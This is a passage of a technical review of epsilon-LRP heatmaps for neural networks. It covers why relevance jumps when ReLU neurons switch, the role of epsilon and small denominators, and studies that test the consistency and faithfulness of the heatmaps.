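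*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) uses this form to compute epsilon-LRP with very little code, and without separate code for each type of network. The program runs an ordinary gradient calculation, multiplies the gradient at each ReLU by a/(a + ε), and multiplies the final result by the pixel values. The listed steps omit the output neuron's fraction, but this doesn't affect the heatmap's pattern because that fraction scales all pixels equally.

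For the first image, h_2 has an activation of 0.01, so with ε = 0.1 its fraction is 0.01/0.11, about 9%. The portions of 2.02 and −2 shrink to about 0.18 each, and further slightly at the output neuron. Little remains to vanish when h_2 switches off. The choice of epsilon determines how much:

| ε | Pixel 2 in (1.01, 1) | Pixel 2 in (1, 1.01) | Difference | Share of the first logit that reaches the pixels |
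|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | −1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | −1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 44% |

Near zero, the fraction z/(z + ε) rises with a slope of 1/ε, so it rises gradually when epsilon is large and effectively jumps when epsilon is tiny. The common default of 10⁻⁶ is too small to smooth the jump between these two images. To smooth a jump, epsilon has to be at least comparable to the pre-activations that a small change in the image can produce, and an epsilon that large also absorbs relevance. For this pair, ε = 0.1 lowers the continuity score from 286 to about 26 but absorbs a tenth of the logit.

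The smoother result isn't more accurate in this example. With ε = 0.1, both heatmaps give pixel 2 positive relevance, even though setting the pixel to zero raises the score in both images. Epsilon makes the heatmaps agree by suppressing h_2, the only neuron through which LRP-0 could capture the pixel's negative effect.

Bassi and colleagues report some indirect evidence that a moderate epsilon matters in practice. They trained classifiers to ignore image backgrounds by penalising any relevance that fell there, using photographs of 120 dog breeds with a misleading clue planted in the backgrounds. With a 50-layer network, penalising gradient × input gave a score of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Three versions based on epsilon-LRP scored between 0.80 and 0.91. The researchers attribute the low score to noise in gradient × input for large images and deep networks. However, the experiment tests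 whether a heatmap is usable as a training signal, and some of the versions differed in more than epsilon.

### More layers mean more switches

The small network has one neuron that can switch between the two images, while a deep network has thousands. In a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 200 neurons, each neuron lies on 200⁹ paths between any one pixel and the output, about 5 × 10²⁰. That is only one path in 200, so one switch may not matter much. But a path counts only if every neuron along it is active, and the chance that at least one of them has switched grows with the number of layers.

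Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how quickly this changes the derivatives of untrained networks with random weights. In their simplest experiment, each network took a single number as input and had 200 ReLU neurons per layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, and the plot looked like a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which one value doesn't help predict the next, and they call such gradients shattered.

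They also proved that the correlation between a neuron's derivatives at two inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the neuron and the output. The derivative is a sum over active paths, and with random weights any two different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths that are active for both inputs make the derivatives similar. The proof assumes that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. A neuron that is active for the first input then has an even chance of being active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input is also active for the second with probability 1/2^L. For ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

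Such independence suits two unrelated images better than two nearly identical ones, which activate mostly the same neurons. If a share p of the neurons active for one image are also active for the other, and each image still activates half of every layer, the same counting gives a correlation of p^L:

| Share of active neurons in common | 15 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
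| 95% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 50% (Balduzzi and colleagues) | 0.00003 | practically 0 |

VGG-16 has 15 layers with ReLUs. Under these assumptions, a change that switches one active neuron in twenty would cut the correlation between the two images' derivatives by more than half at that depth. Because the pixel values hardly differ between the images, the LRP-0 heatmap changes about as much as the derivatives do.

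It is uncertain how far this carries over to trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their analysis applies at the start of training and that shattering should decrease afterwards. They did find the same loss of structure in convolutional networks on real photographs, and a much slower loss in networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. But training doesn't remove the switches. Balduzzi and colleagues also note that the number of regions in which a ReLU network is linear can grow exponentially with depth, and the derivatives can jump at every border between regions.

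Ancona and colleagues' results on Inception V3, a trained deep classifier for photographs, are consistent with this. All the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, and the heatmaps had fine-grained noise. The methods worked much better on simpler networks. The networks differed in more than depth, so these results support the account but don't prove it.

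Relevance can jump when neurons switch on or off, and the neurons most likely to switch after a tiny change to the image are those with pre-activations near zero. Epsilon suppresses these neurons most, because the fraction z/(z + ε) is smallest for them. It also suppresses weakly active neurons that would not have switched.

### Small denominators are usually not the cause

Another common explanation for erratic relevance is that LRP-0 divides by pre-activations close to zero. Bach and colleagues gave this explanation when they introduced epsilon, and the 2026 review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* still describes epsilon as a guard against instability when weighted activations are near zero. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) calls division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods and proposes a rule that mostly avoids it.

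The ratio z_jk / z_k is indeed unbounded. But LRP-0 multiplies it by R_k, and in a ReLU network R_k equals z_k times the derivative c_k. The small number appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels. The neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 and a relevance of 0.02 has a derivative of 2. Moving it towards its threshold gives

| Contributions | Pre-activation | Relevance | Portions sent down |
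|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −4.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 and −9.98 |
| 5 and −4.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 10 and −9.998 |
| 5 and −4.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 10 and −9.9998 |
| 5 and −5.0001 | −0.0001 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Over the first three rows, the denominator shrinks by a factor of 100, but the portions hardly change. The jump comes in the last row, when the neuron switches off.

The noise also can't come from the division because gradient × input yields the same heatmap without dividing. Shrikumar and colleagues noted that computing the result this way removes the numerical problem altogether. When division is used, the only remaining numerical concern is 0/0, which any positive epsilon prevents. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), three of whom are among LRP's inventors, attribute the poor heatmaps of LRP-0 to noisy gradients.

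Nyiri and Gibaru offer two demonstrations of the small-denominator problem. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on handwritten digits with an uneven grey background, and found that the pixels LRP-0 ranked highest did not represent the digit well. They found the results for VGG-16 on photographs similarly disappointing. But noisy derivatives would produce the same results, so these examples don't show which explanation is right. The grey background also matters. In ordinary digit images the black background is coded as zero, so gradient × input gives it no relevance.

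### Where small denominators do cause jumps

The cancellation requires a neuron's relevance to shrink in proportion to the number LRP divides by. Some common choices break that proportion.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator is one. Suppose h_2 has a bias of 0.5, which keeps it active for both images:

| | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to h_2, without bias | 0.01 | −0.01 |
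| Pre-activation of h_2, with bias | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Logit | 3.03 | 2.99 |
| Pixels 1 and 2, bias in the denominator | 3.03 and −1 | 3 and −1.01 |
| Pixels 1 and 2, bias left out | 104.03 and −101 | −97 and 99.99 |

No neuron switches here, and LRP-0 gives nearly the same heatmap for both images if the denominator includes the bias. Without the bias, it divides a relevance of about 1 by 0.01 for one image and by −0.01 for the other, which produces wildly different heatmaps. These still add up exactly to the logit, while the heatmaps computed with the bias don't, so a conservation check would favour the wrong version. Epsilon limits the jump but can't make the result continuous, because its sign flips with the denominator's. With ε = 0.1, the relevance that h_2 sends to pixel 2 still jumps from about −10 to about 10 as the pixel values cross. Nyiri and Gibaru's printed formula for LRP-0 has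 no bias in the denominator, although their definition of a neuron includes one. If their code follows the formula, small denominators may well have contributed to the heatmaps they show.

The choice of activation function can also break the proportion. The sigmoid function has a value of 0.5 at zero, so a sigmoid neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 has an activation of about 0.5. The ratio g(z)/z, which LRP uses in place of the slope, is then about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. At a pre-activation of −0.01, the ratio is about −50. The hyperbolic tangent is zero at zero, and its ratio stays close to 1 nearby. Bach and colleagues proposed their formula for functions that are zero at zero, naming the hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues compared networks with four activation functions on handwritten digits. They found that epsilon-LRP failed for the sigmoid and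 for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is also above zero at zero, with the relevance concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that the unbounded ratio was the cause but did not test this separately.

Mixing rules within one network can have the same effect. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs with negative contributions together receive −1 times the neuron's relevance, however small those contributions are. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2.99 and contributions of 3 and −0.01. The αβ-rule gives the second input a relevance of −2.99, whereas LRP-0 would give it −0.01. If that input is itself a neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99, its pre-activation is 0.01. Applying LRP-0 in the layer below divides −2.99 by 0.01 and multiplies the result by each contribution, which gives relevances of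 −1,495 and 1,492. Using LRP-0 in both layers would give −5 and 4.99.

Some mixtures of rules don't cause these jumps. The z+ rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions only. If the bias isn't positive, this sum is at least as large as the activation of the neuron whose relevance the rule redistributes, so the relevance passed to a weakly active neuron in the layer below shrinks with that lower neuron's activation. In the αβ example, setting epsilon to 1 in the lower layer reduces the two portions to about −14.8 and 14.8. Bach and colleagues designed epsilon for this purpose.

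## Tests of consistency across images

Few researchers have measured how much epsilon-LRP heatmaps differ between images. Most of the relevant experiments used gradient × input or another LRP rule instead. Results for gradient × input also apply to epsilon-LRP if the network has ReLUs and epsilon is tiny, because the two methods then give nearly the same heatmap. This isn't true of results for rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

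### The largest change near one image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, did test epsilon-LRP itself. They argue that an explanation of one input should stay roughly constant for inputs close to it, and they measure failures with a score for each image x:

L(x) = max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The score is the largest change in the heatmap per unit of change in the image, taken over the images x′ in a small region around x. It is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change. Montavon and colleagues' continuity measure uses almost the same ratio but takes the maximum over all pairs of images.

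In the small network from the earlier sections, if each pixel may change by at most 0.1, no neuron switches on or off around the image (2, 1), and LRP-0 scores 3. Around (1.01, 1), the neuron h_2 can switch off, and the score is about 400. Epsilon-LRP with ε = 0.1 lowers that to about 36. Computing local scores for many images can therefore show how common such high scores are.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed the score for 100 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network. They couldn't maximise the ratio exactly, so they used a search program that tried up to 200 altered copies of each digit. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 200 attempts may well miss the worst case, and the true scores could be higher. They report that these minor alterations significantly affected every method. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses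 to altered inputs, was affected most. Adding random noise to a single digit also changed the explanations considerably, although the predicted probability barely moved.

This is direct evidence that epsilon-LRP heatmaps can be unstable, but it doesn't show how unstable they are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola plotted their scores without listing the values, and in the text they single out LIME and occlusion (which covers parts of the image), not epsilon-LRP. They don't report the epsilon they used for LRP. The "ε = 0.1" in their paper is the size of the search region. If LRP's epsilon was tiny and the network had ReLUs, epsilon-LRP and gradient × input were nearly the same method, so their results are close to being one result.

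Another weakness of using this score to compare methods is that it depends on the magnitude of the relevances. Dividing every relevance by ten divides the score by ten, although the normalised heatmaps stay the same. A large epsilon therefore looks more stable partly because it absorbs relevance. A fairer comparison would first scale each method's heatmaps to a common magnitude.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested photographs, but the search was too slow to run on a large sample. In their published example, the predicted probability for a photograph of a dog went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the heatmap changed markedly. The heatmap came from plain gradients, so the example provides little evidence about LRP.

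### A digit sliding across the frame

Montavon and colleagues tested continuity by moving a handwritten digit from left to right across the image in small steps. At each step they explained a convolutional network's score for the class "2" and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. Relevance should move from the left quarters to the right ones along with the digit, and the test is whether it does so smoothly.

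The comparison covered sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and deep Taylor LRP, which uses the z+ rule in the hidden layers, but not epsilon-LRP. The network's score varied relatively little, but the relevance from the first two methods varied strongly. Only deep Taylor LRP gave reasonably continuous curves. The result for gradient × input suggests that epsilon-LRP with a tiny epsilon would also do badly, but it doesn't show how much a larger epsilon would help.

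The experiment also follows only one digit, and the curves are compared only by eye. Summing relevance over each quarter of the image can hide instability, because a positive jump at one pixel and a negative jump at its neighbour cancel out.

Montavon and colleagues explain the pattern with a network that computes the larger of two pixel values:

f = ReLU(½·ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ½·ReLU(x_2 − x_1) + ½·ReLU(x_1 + x_2))

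The relevances of pixels 1 and 2 for two nearly identical images are:

| Method | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, gradient × input | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Epsilon-LRP, ε = 0.1 | 0.48 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.48 |
| z+ rule | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

The output is 1.01 for both images. LRP-0 gives all the relevance to the larger pixel, so all of it moves when the other pixel becomes the larger one. The epsilon-LRP heatmap changes much less between the images at this epsilon, but its relevance adds up to about 14% less than the output. The z+ heatmap also changes little, and its relevance adds up to the full output.

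### Different images of the same class

*Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) proposes a standard called conceptual uniformity for images that are not near-copies of each other. A method meets it if it consistently assigns relevance to features inside or outside the object. Tjoa and Guan want the standard to be flexible enough to allow for predictions that partly depend on the background.

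They argue for it on the grounds that people can invent explanations for a heatmap in hindsight. A heatmap for a handwritten 3 might highlight the area around the middle prong, which sounds like a sensible reason to call the digit a 3. But if the heatmaps of other 3s highlight other places, the viewer probably made up that reason after seeing the heatmap.

Tjoa and Guan trained four convolutional networks on MNIST and compared LRP heatmaps by eye. The heatmaps for different 2s differed in shape. For one 2, positive relevance lay around the open curve at the centre and left, but in other correctly classified digits it was concentrated in a few intense spots. They conclude that the heatmaps lack conceptual uniformity and that the field needs an agreed set of correct heatmaps to compare against.

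The observation is useful, but it is weak evidence about epsilon-LRP. The paper doesn't state which LRP rule produced the heatmaps, and it gives no numerical score for uniformity. One of its comparisons also mixes correct and incorrect predictions, because the networks misclassified seven of the fourteen digits shown. The heatmap for a misclassified 5 may well differ from the heatmap for a correctly classified 5.

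An earlier study did have a score, but not for uniformity. Tjoa, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Extraction of Interpretable Information for Ischemic Stroke Imaging*, applied the z+ rule to networks that outline stroke damage in brain scans. They had scans from 43 patients and measured what fraction of a reference region the heatmap covered:

D = |heatmap ∩ region| / |region|

When the region was the scan itself, the average for one group of networks was 0.0079, so the heatmaps covered less than 1% of the scan. Filtering out the strongest relevance signals raised the average to 0.2587.

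This coefficient compares each heatmap only with the same patient's scan, not with other patients' heatmaps. Two heatmaps could each cover a quarter of the brain without overlapping. A heatmap that covered the entire image would get a perfect score of 1.

### How the coding of pixel values changes the heatmap

Two heatmaps are comparable only if the images entered the network in the same numerical form. Venter's master's dissertation, *Interpreting deep neural networks with sample sets* (2022), tested this by training a separate network for each of five ranges of pixel values. Venter used MNIST and artificial images of white curves, such as sines and cosines, on black.

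Only the white strokes received relevance when pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and only the black background did when they ran from −1 to 0. With ranges of −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, both could receive relevance, and the heatmaps for all three ranges highlighted similar areas. For a sine curve, these areas included the empty corners at the bottom left and top right, which help distinguish it from the other curves.

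Venter's main heatmaps use a composite of LRP-0 at the output, epsilon-LRP with ε = 10⁻¹⁶ in the upper and middle layers, and the αβ-rule in the layers below. A pixel coded as zero gets no relevance under any of these rules.

The last three ranges are also similar because doubling all pixel values and halving the first layer's weights leaves every contribution unchanged. Shifting the values, however, can change the contributions. For example, a pixel with value 0.25 and weight 4 contributes 1. If the range changes from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], the pixel's value becomes −0.5. To keep the network's output the same, the weight becomes 2 and the bias rises by 2. The pixel now contributes −1, so it appears as evidence against the class instead of for it, even though the photograph and the network's output are the same.

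Venter retrained the network for each range, so small differences between the heatmaps could come from either the coding or the training. Comparisons between studies have the same problem and usually involve different networks as well.

### One heatmap for a group of images

If the heatmaps for a class were consistent enough, a single one could represent many images. Venter tested this by sorting the images of each class into groups that activate exactly the same neurons in a chosen layer. For groups of more than 100 images, Venter averaged the pixel values of five randomly chosen members and used LRP to produce a heatmap for the average image. The dissertation describes these heatmaps as highly similar to those of individual images.

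The heatmap of an average image can differ from the average of the individual heatmaps. In the small network, LRP-0 gives the image (2, 1) relevances of 6 and −1 and the image (1, 2) relevances of 1 and 2, so the average heatmap is 3.5 and 0.5. The average image is (1.5, 1.5), for which h_2 is inactive, and its relevances are 1.5 and 1.5. For LRP-0, the two procedures are guaranteed to agree only if all the images activate the same neurons in every layer, because the derivatives are then identical. Venter's groups meet this condition in only one layer.

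In the seventh of ten hidden layers, all the large groups of zeros shared 34 active neurons, and each group had only one to five others. Layers nearer the pixels had more distinct activation patterns. In this network, then, most of the switching between one zero and the next seems to happen in the lower layers, and the upper layers respond similarly to most zeros.

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) tested a shared heatmap more quantitatively, using brain-wave recordings instead of images. The researchers combined the LRP heatmaps of many recordings into one, removed each recording's inputs in the order of relevance set by that shared heatmap, and measured how the network's output changed. On average, the shared heatmap did about as well as individual heatmaps from gradient × input, but its success varied more between recordings. This suggests that the recordings share a substantial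 pattern but also differ, or appear to differ, from one another. The network was a transformer, for which LRP needs special rules, so the result doesn't isolate epsilon-LRP either.

### Recent studies mostly compare something else

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added few measurements across images. Several newer consistency studies hold the input fixed and compare networks trained from different random starting weights. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) did this for heart recordings in *Signal or noise?*, using 12 methods that included gradient × input but not LRP. For most methods, the average correlation between the explanations of different networks was 0.41 to 0.65. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a higher figure for LIME on photographs, about 0.85, but didn't test LRP. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages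 of LRP attributions* (2025) is about averages of LRP results.

Medical researchers continue to compare LRP heatmaps between patients, usually without testing whether the comparison is valid. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies, found that 62 had not evaluated robustness. The others looked at population-level explanations, such as whether two sources of training data led to similar results. *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* describes applying epsilon-LRP to brain scans using the same settings for every patient, including ε = 10⁻⁸. Identical settings remove one source of inconsistency, but an epsilon that small does practically nothing to smooth the jumps.

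Brain size also affects comparisons between patients. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* points out that conservation spreads the same score over more voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in a larger brain. If two people have a predicted age of 60 and one has a brain with 20% more voxels, that brain's average relevance per voxel is about 17% lower, even if the network treats both brains alike.

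Conservation does not guarantee stable heatmaps. In the small network, LRP-0 conserves the network's score exactly, but the relevance of pixel 2 still jumps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says conservation makes LRP explanations stable. The review gives sounder practical advice when it recommends that researchers report the LRP rule and its settings, and check consistency across networks and datasets.

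### The network may really use a pixel differently

The main objection to all these tests is that a good heatmap should vary when the network's behaviour does. In a nonlinear network, a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so the same pixel can raise a class's score in one image and lower it in another. Differences between heatmaps therefore don't prove that there is an error.

The network that picks the larger of two values outputs pixel 1's value when pixel 1 is larger and pixel 2's value otherwise. A heatmap that assigns all the relevance to whichever pixel is larger describes this network accurately, but it fails the continuity test because the relevance jumps from one pixel to the other when the other becomes larger.

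Conceptual uniformity has a similar difficulty. The competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag could do so only in photographs that had the tag. It would have had to use something else in photographs without one, so uniform heatmaps would have hidden its flaw.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection and answer that it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a network wants an exact trace from output to input, including any reliance on background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject matter, such as a disease, needs the features that the network uses consistently. They suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may even have to be more robust than the network. The first purpose seems more relevant to a heatmap that is supposed to show where a score came from, and such a heatmap would be distorted if it were more stable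 than the network.

The network's contribution to the instability depends partly on how smooth its output is. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that a smoother prediction function guarantees more stable explanations for several methods, including SHAP, which estimates each input's average effect. They did not cover LRP, and the guarantee doesn't extend directly to LRP-0, because a ReLU network's derivatives can jump where its score barely changes. The network therefore accounts for some of the variation between heatmaps, but not all of it.

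### Telling real variation from artefacts

For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, simple algebra shows where a change in relevance comes from. A pixel's relevance is its value x times the derivative c. Between two images it changes by

x′c′ − xc = (x′ − x)·c′ + x·(c′ − c)

The first term is due to the pixel's own value and the second to the derivative, which measures how the network responds to that pixel. For pixel 2 in the images (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), the terms are 0.01 and 2, so nearly the whole jump comes from the derivative.

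The next step is to check whether the pixel's effect on the score changed as well. One way is the earlier test of setting the pixel to zero. The table adds the images (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the two nearly identical ones:

| Image | Relevance of pixel 2 (LRP-0) | Effect of pixel 2 (score with it minus score without it) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (1.01, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | −0.99 |

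In the first pair of images, the pixel's effect differs by 1, but its relevance differs by 3. In the second pair, the effect is almost the same, but the relevance reverses sign. If the effect is measured by removing the pixel, the first difference in relevance is real but exaggerated, and the second is an artefact. If it is measured by making tiny changes to the pixel, both differences are real, because the derivative changes sign. A consistency test therefore has to specify which effect the heatmap is meant to show.

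A second approach recodes the pixels and adjusts the first layer so that the network's output stays the same for every image. Any change in the heatmap is then due to the heatmap method.

*Fact or Artifact?* (Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues, 2023) reports a related check on heatmaps from a rule that keeps only positive contributions. The artificial images contained two squares, and only the left one distinguished the classes. One type of network received each image as a sequence of strips. When the strips were columns, the average heatmap had horizontal stripes, and when they were rows, it had vertical ones. The images contained no stripes, so these had to be artefacts. They remained after averaging over all the images of a class, which shows that a pattern can be highly consistent and still be wrong.

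The same experiments show that knowing which pixels carry the information doesn't establish which pixels a particular network uses. In an ordinary fully connected network, the useless right square received about as much relevance as the left one. This may not be an error in LRP, since the network may have used both squares. When Landt-Hayen and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on large weights, practically all the relevance within the squares moved to the left one. On real sea-temperature data, they also got two complementary heatmap patterns from networks with identical settings, because of randomness in training.

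*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* is one of the few studies that ran epsilon-LRP by itself (with ε = 0.1) over many inputs. The researchers trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables. Because the system's equations are known, they could calculate how the explanation should vary from one state to the next. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but its explanations could differ most from the calculated ones where the forecasts were best. The cause is unclear because the calculated explanations describe the physics, and the network may compute the same forecast in a different way. Finding the cause would require a reference calculated from the network itself, by changing its inputs and measuring how its output changes.

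## Whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the network uses

A heatmap can stay the same across similar images and still highlight pixels that don't affect the network's output. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that removing the pixels it ranks as relevant changes the output. The usual test is pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues first applied to black-and-white digits.

### Removing pixels in order of relevance

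Pixel-flipping has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest relevance to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixel with an uninformative value, run the network again and record the score.
3. Replace the next pixel as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the drop in score over all the steps.

If the network depends on the pixels at the top of the ranking, the score falls early and the average drop is large. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, call this average the area over the perturbation curve:

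AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of steps. The result is then averaged over many images.

The three-pixel linear classifier from the first section had relevances of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and a score of 1.8. Setting its pixels to zero one after another gives:

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
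|---|---|---|
| By relevance (pixels 1, 2, 3) | 1.8, 0.3, −0.2, 0.3 | 1.25 |
| By sensitivity (pixels 2, 1, 3) | 1.8, 1.3, −0.2, 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Lowest relevance first (pixels 3, 2, 1) | 1.8, 2.3, 1.8, 0.3 | 0.25 |

Here, removing pixels in order of relevance lowers the logit at least as fast as any other order, because each pixel's relevance equals the drop that its removal causes. In a deep network, the relevance and the drop can differ. For the image (1, 1.01), LRP-0 on the small network ranks pixel 2 just ahead of pixel 1. Pixel-flipping reveals this error, because removing pixel 2 raises the logit, whereas removing pixel 1 would lower it from 2.01 to 1.01.

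AOPC can miss other errors because it depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. For the image (1.01, 1), LRP-0 gave pixel 2 a relevance of −1, and epsilon-LRP with ε = 0.1 gave it 0.73. Both methods rank pixel 1 first, so they get the same AOPC, although only LRP-0 gives pixel 2 the right sign.

### Damaged images are unlike the training data

The result also depends on the replacement value. Replacing pixel 2 of the linear classifier with mid-grey (0.5) instead of black raises the pixel's contribution from 0.5 to 2.5, which raises the score by 2. Ranking by relevance then no longer gives the best order.

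A more basic problem is that the network was never trained on photographs with holes or patches of noise. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, warn that the network's output for such images may be unreliable. The score may fall because the network relied on the missing pixels, or only because the damaged image is unlike its training data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises a similar objection for weather data, where physical laws link the variables and changing one alone can create an impossible state. It suggests changing physically coherent groups of variables together.

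Removing the same number of pixels in a random order gives a useful comparison. But the pixels removed in heatmap order may be concentrated on one object, while those removed at random are scattered, and a network could respond differently to the two patterns.

Another remedy, called Remove And Retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the result. Images with deleted pixels are then familiar to the network being tested, but it is no longer the original network. Osman and colleagues suspect that this is why several methods that did well in their own experiments did no better than random in a retraining study. When inputs are correlated, the new network may also stay accurate by using a substitute for the information that the original network used.

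### Epsilon-LRP on photographs

Samek and colleagues adapted pixel-flipping to colour photographs by replacing squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random noise. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the noise. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. One existing network classified the ILSVRC2012 images and another the two sets of scenes.

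The comparison included epsilon-LRP with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The other methods were sensitivity maps, which show the size of the derivative at each pixel, and deconvolution, which sends a signal back through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way. Samek and colleagues plotted the AOPC as curves relative to a random order and did not list the values. The ranking was:

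| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP | Highest, slightly above the αβ-rule |
| αβ-rule | Above deconvolution on all three collections |
| Deconvolution | Closest competitor to LRP, clearly above random |
| Sensitivity maps | Below random on SUN397, above it at first on MIT Places |

All the methods had a much smaller advantage over a random order of removal on the scenes than on the objects. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so the order matters less.

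This is the most direct evidence that epsilon-LRP is faithful, but it is limited. The written comparison groups the two values of epsilon together, although they can produce very different heatmaps. Samek and colleagues also expected the epsilon-rule and the αβ-rule to perform alike with tuned settings, so the epsilon-rule's small lead is weak evidence that it is better.

The comparison did not include gradient × input, so the poor result for sensitivity maps doesn't show that LRP improves on it. The sensitivity maps discarded the sign of the derivative and left out the pixel values, so they could rank evidence against the class first, and removing such evidence raises the score. In a ReLU network, gradient × input might have done about as well as epsilon-LRP with a small epsilon.

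### Scenes where only one object matters

Osman and colleagues designed a test that leaves the images intact. They rendered 10,000 scenes with three to ten simple objects on a grey background and generated nearly 40,000 questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer to each question depends on only one object in the scene, so most of the relevance should fall on that object. The network they studied answered 98.2% of the questions correctly.

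They used two measures:

mass accuracy = relevance on the object / relevance in the whole image

rank accuracy = number of the K most relevant pixels that lie on the object / K

K is the number of pixels in the object. If an object has 400 pixels and 300 of the heatmap's 400 most relevant pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. The average object covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a random heatmap would score about 0.03 on both measures.

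Osman and colleagues tested several LRP rules on CLEVR-XAI, an expanded version of the benchmark. They report that the epsilon rule with ε = 0.001 in every layer "performed very poorly", but give no figure. The best version, which used the z+ rule in the hidden layers and a separate rule for the pixels, reached a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72. A composite that used the epsilon rule only in the last three layers scored nearly as high.

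With so small an epsilon, gradient × input offers a rough estimate of the missing figure. The original benchmark gives these averages for correctly answered questions:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule in all layers | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Random heatmap (calculated) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

(Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a reference image to the actual one.)

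If epsilon-LRP scored about as low as gradient × input, nearly three-quarters of its top-ranked pixels lay off the object, though its score was still well above chance. This may be partly because pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the grey background was not zero and could receive relevance. Osman and colleagues expect that gradient × input would have done better with pixel values centred on zero, and the same should apply to epsilon-LRP.

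The mass accuracies are also higher than ordinary heatmaps would give. Osman and colleagues tried six ways of combining the three colour channels, and squaring the relevances gave the highest accuracies. If an object has a relevance of 3 and the background 1, the object holds 75% of the total, but 90% after squaring. For the z+ rule, adding up the channels and ignoring the sign gave a mass accuracy of 0.53 instead of 0.80.

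The network may also have used something other than the right object. For example, shadows can reveal an object's shape, but this test counts them as background. Questions about colour avoid that problem because the colour is visible only on the object itself, and restricting CLEVR-XAI to these questions hardly changed the scores. In one wrong answer, the network called a yellow ball brown, and the LRP heatmap highlighted a brown cylinder. The heatmap's mass accuracy was zero, although it probably highlighted the object the network had used.

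LRP's developers took part in both studies. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, Samek describes LRP as the product of a joint project with Klaus-Robert Müller and welcomes its high score in CLEVR-XAI. Independent replication would make the favourable results more convincing. The poor result for the epsilon rule is easier to trust, since the researchers had no obvious interest in finding it.

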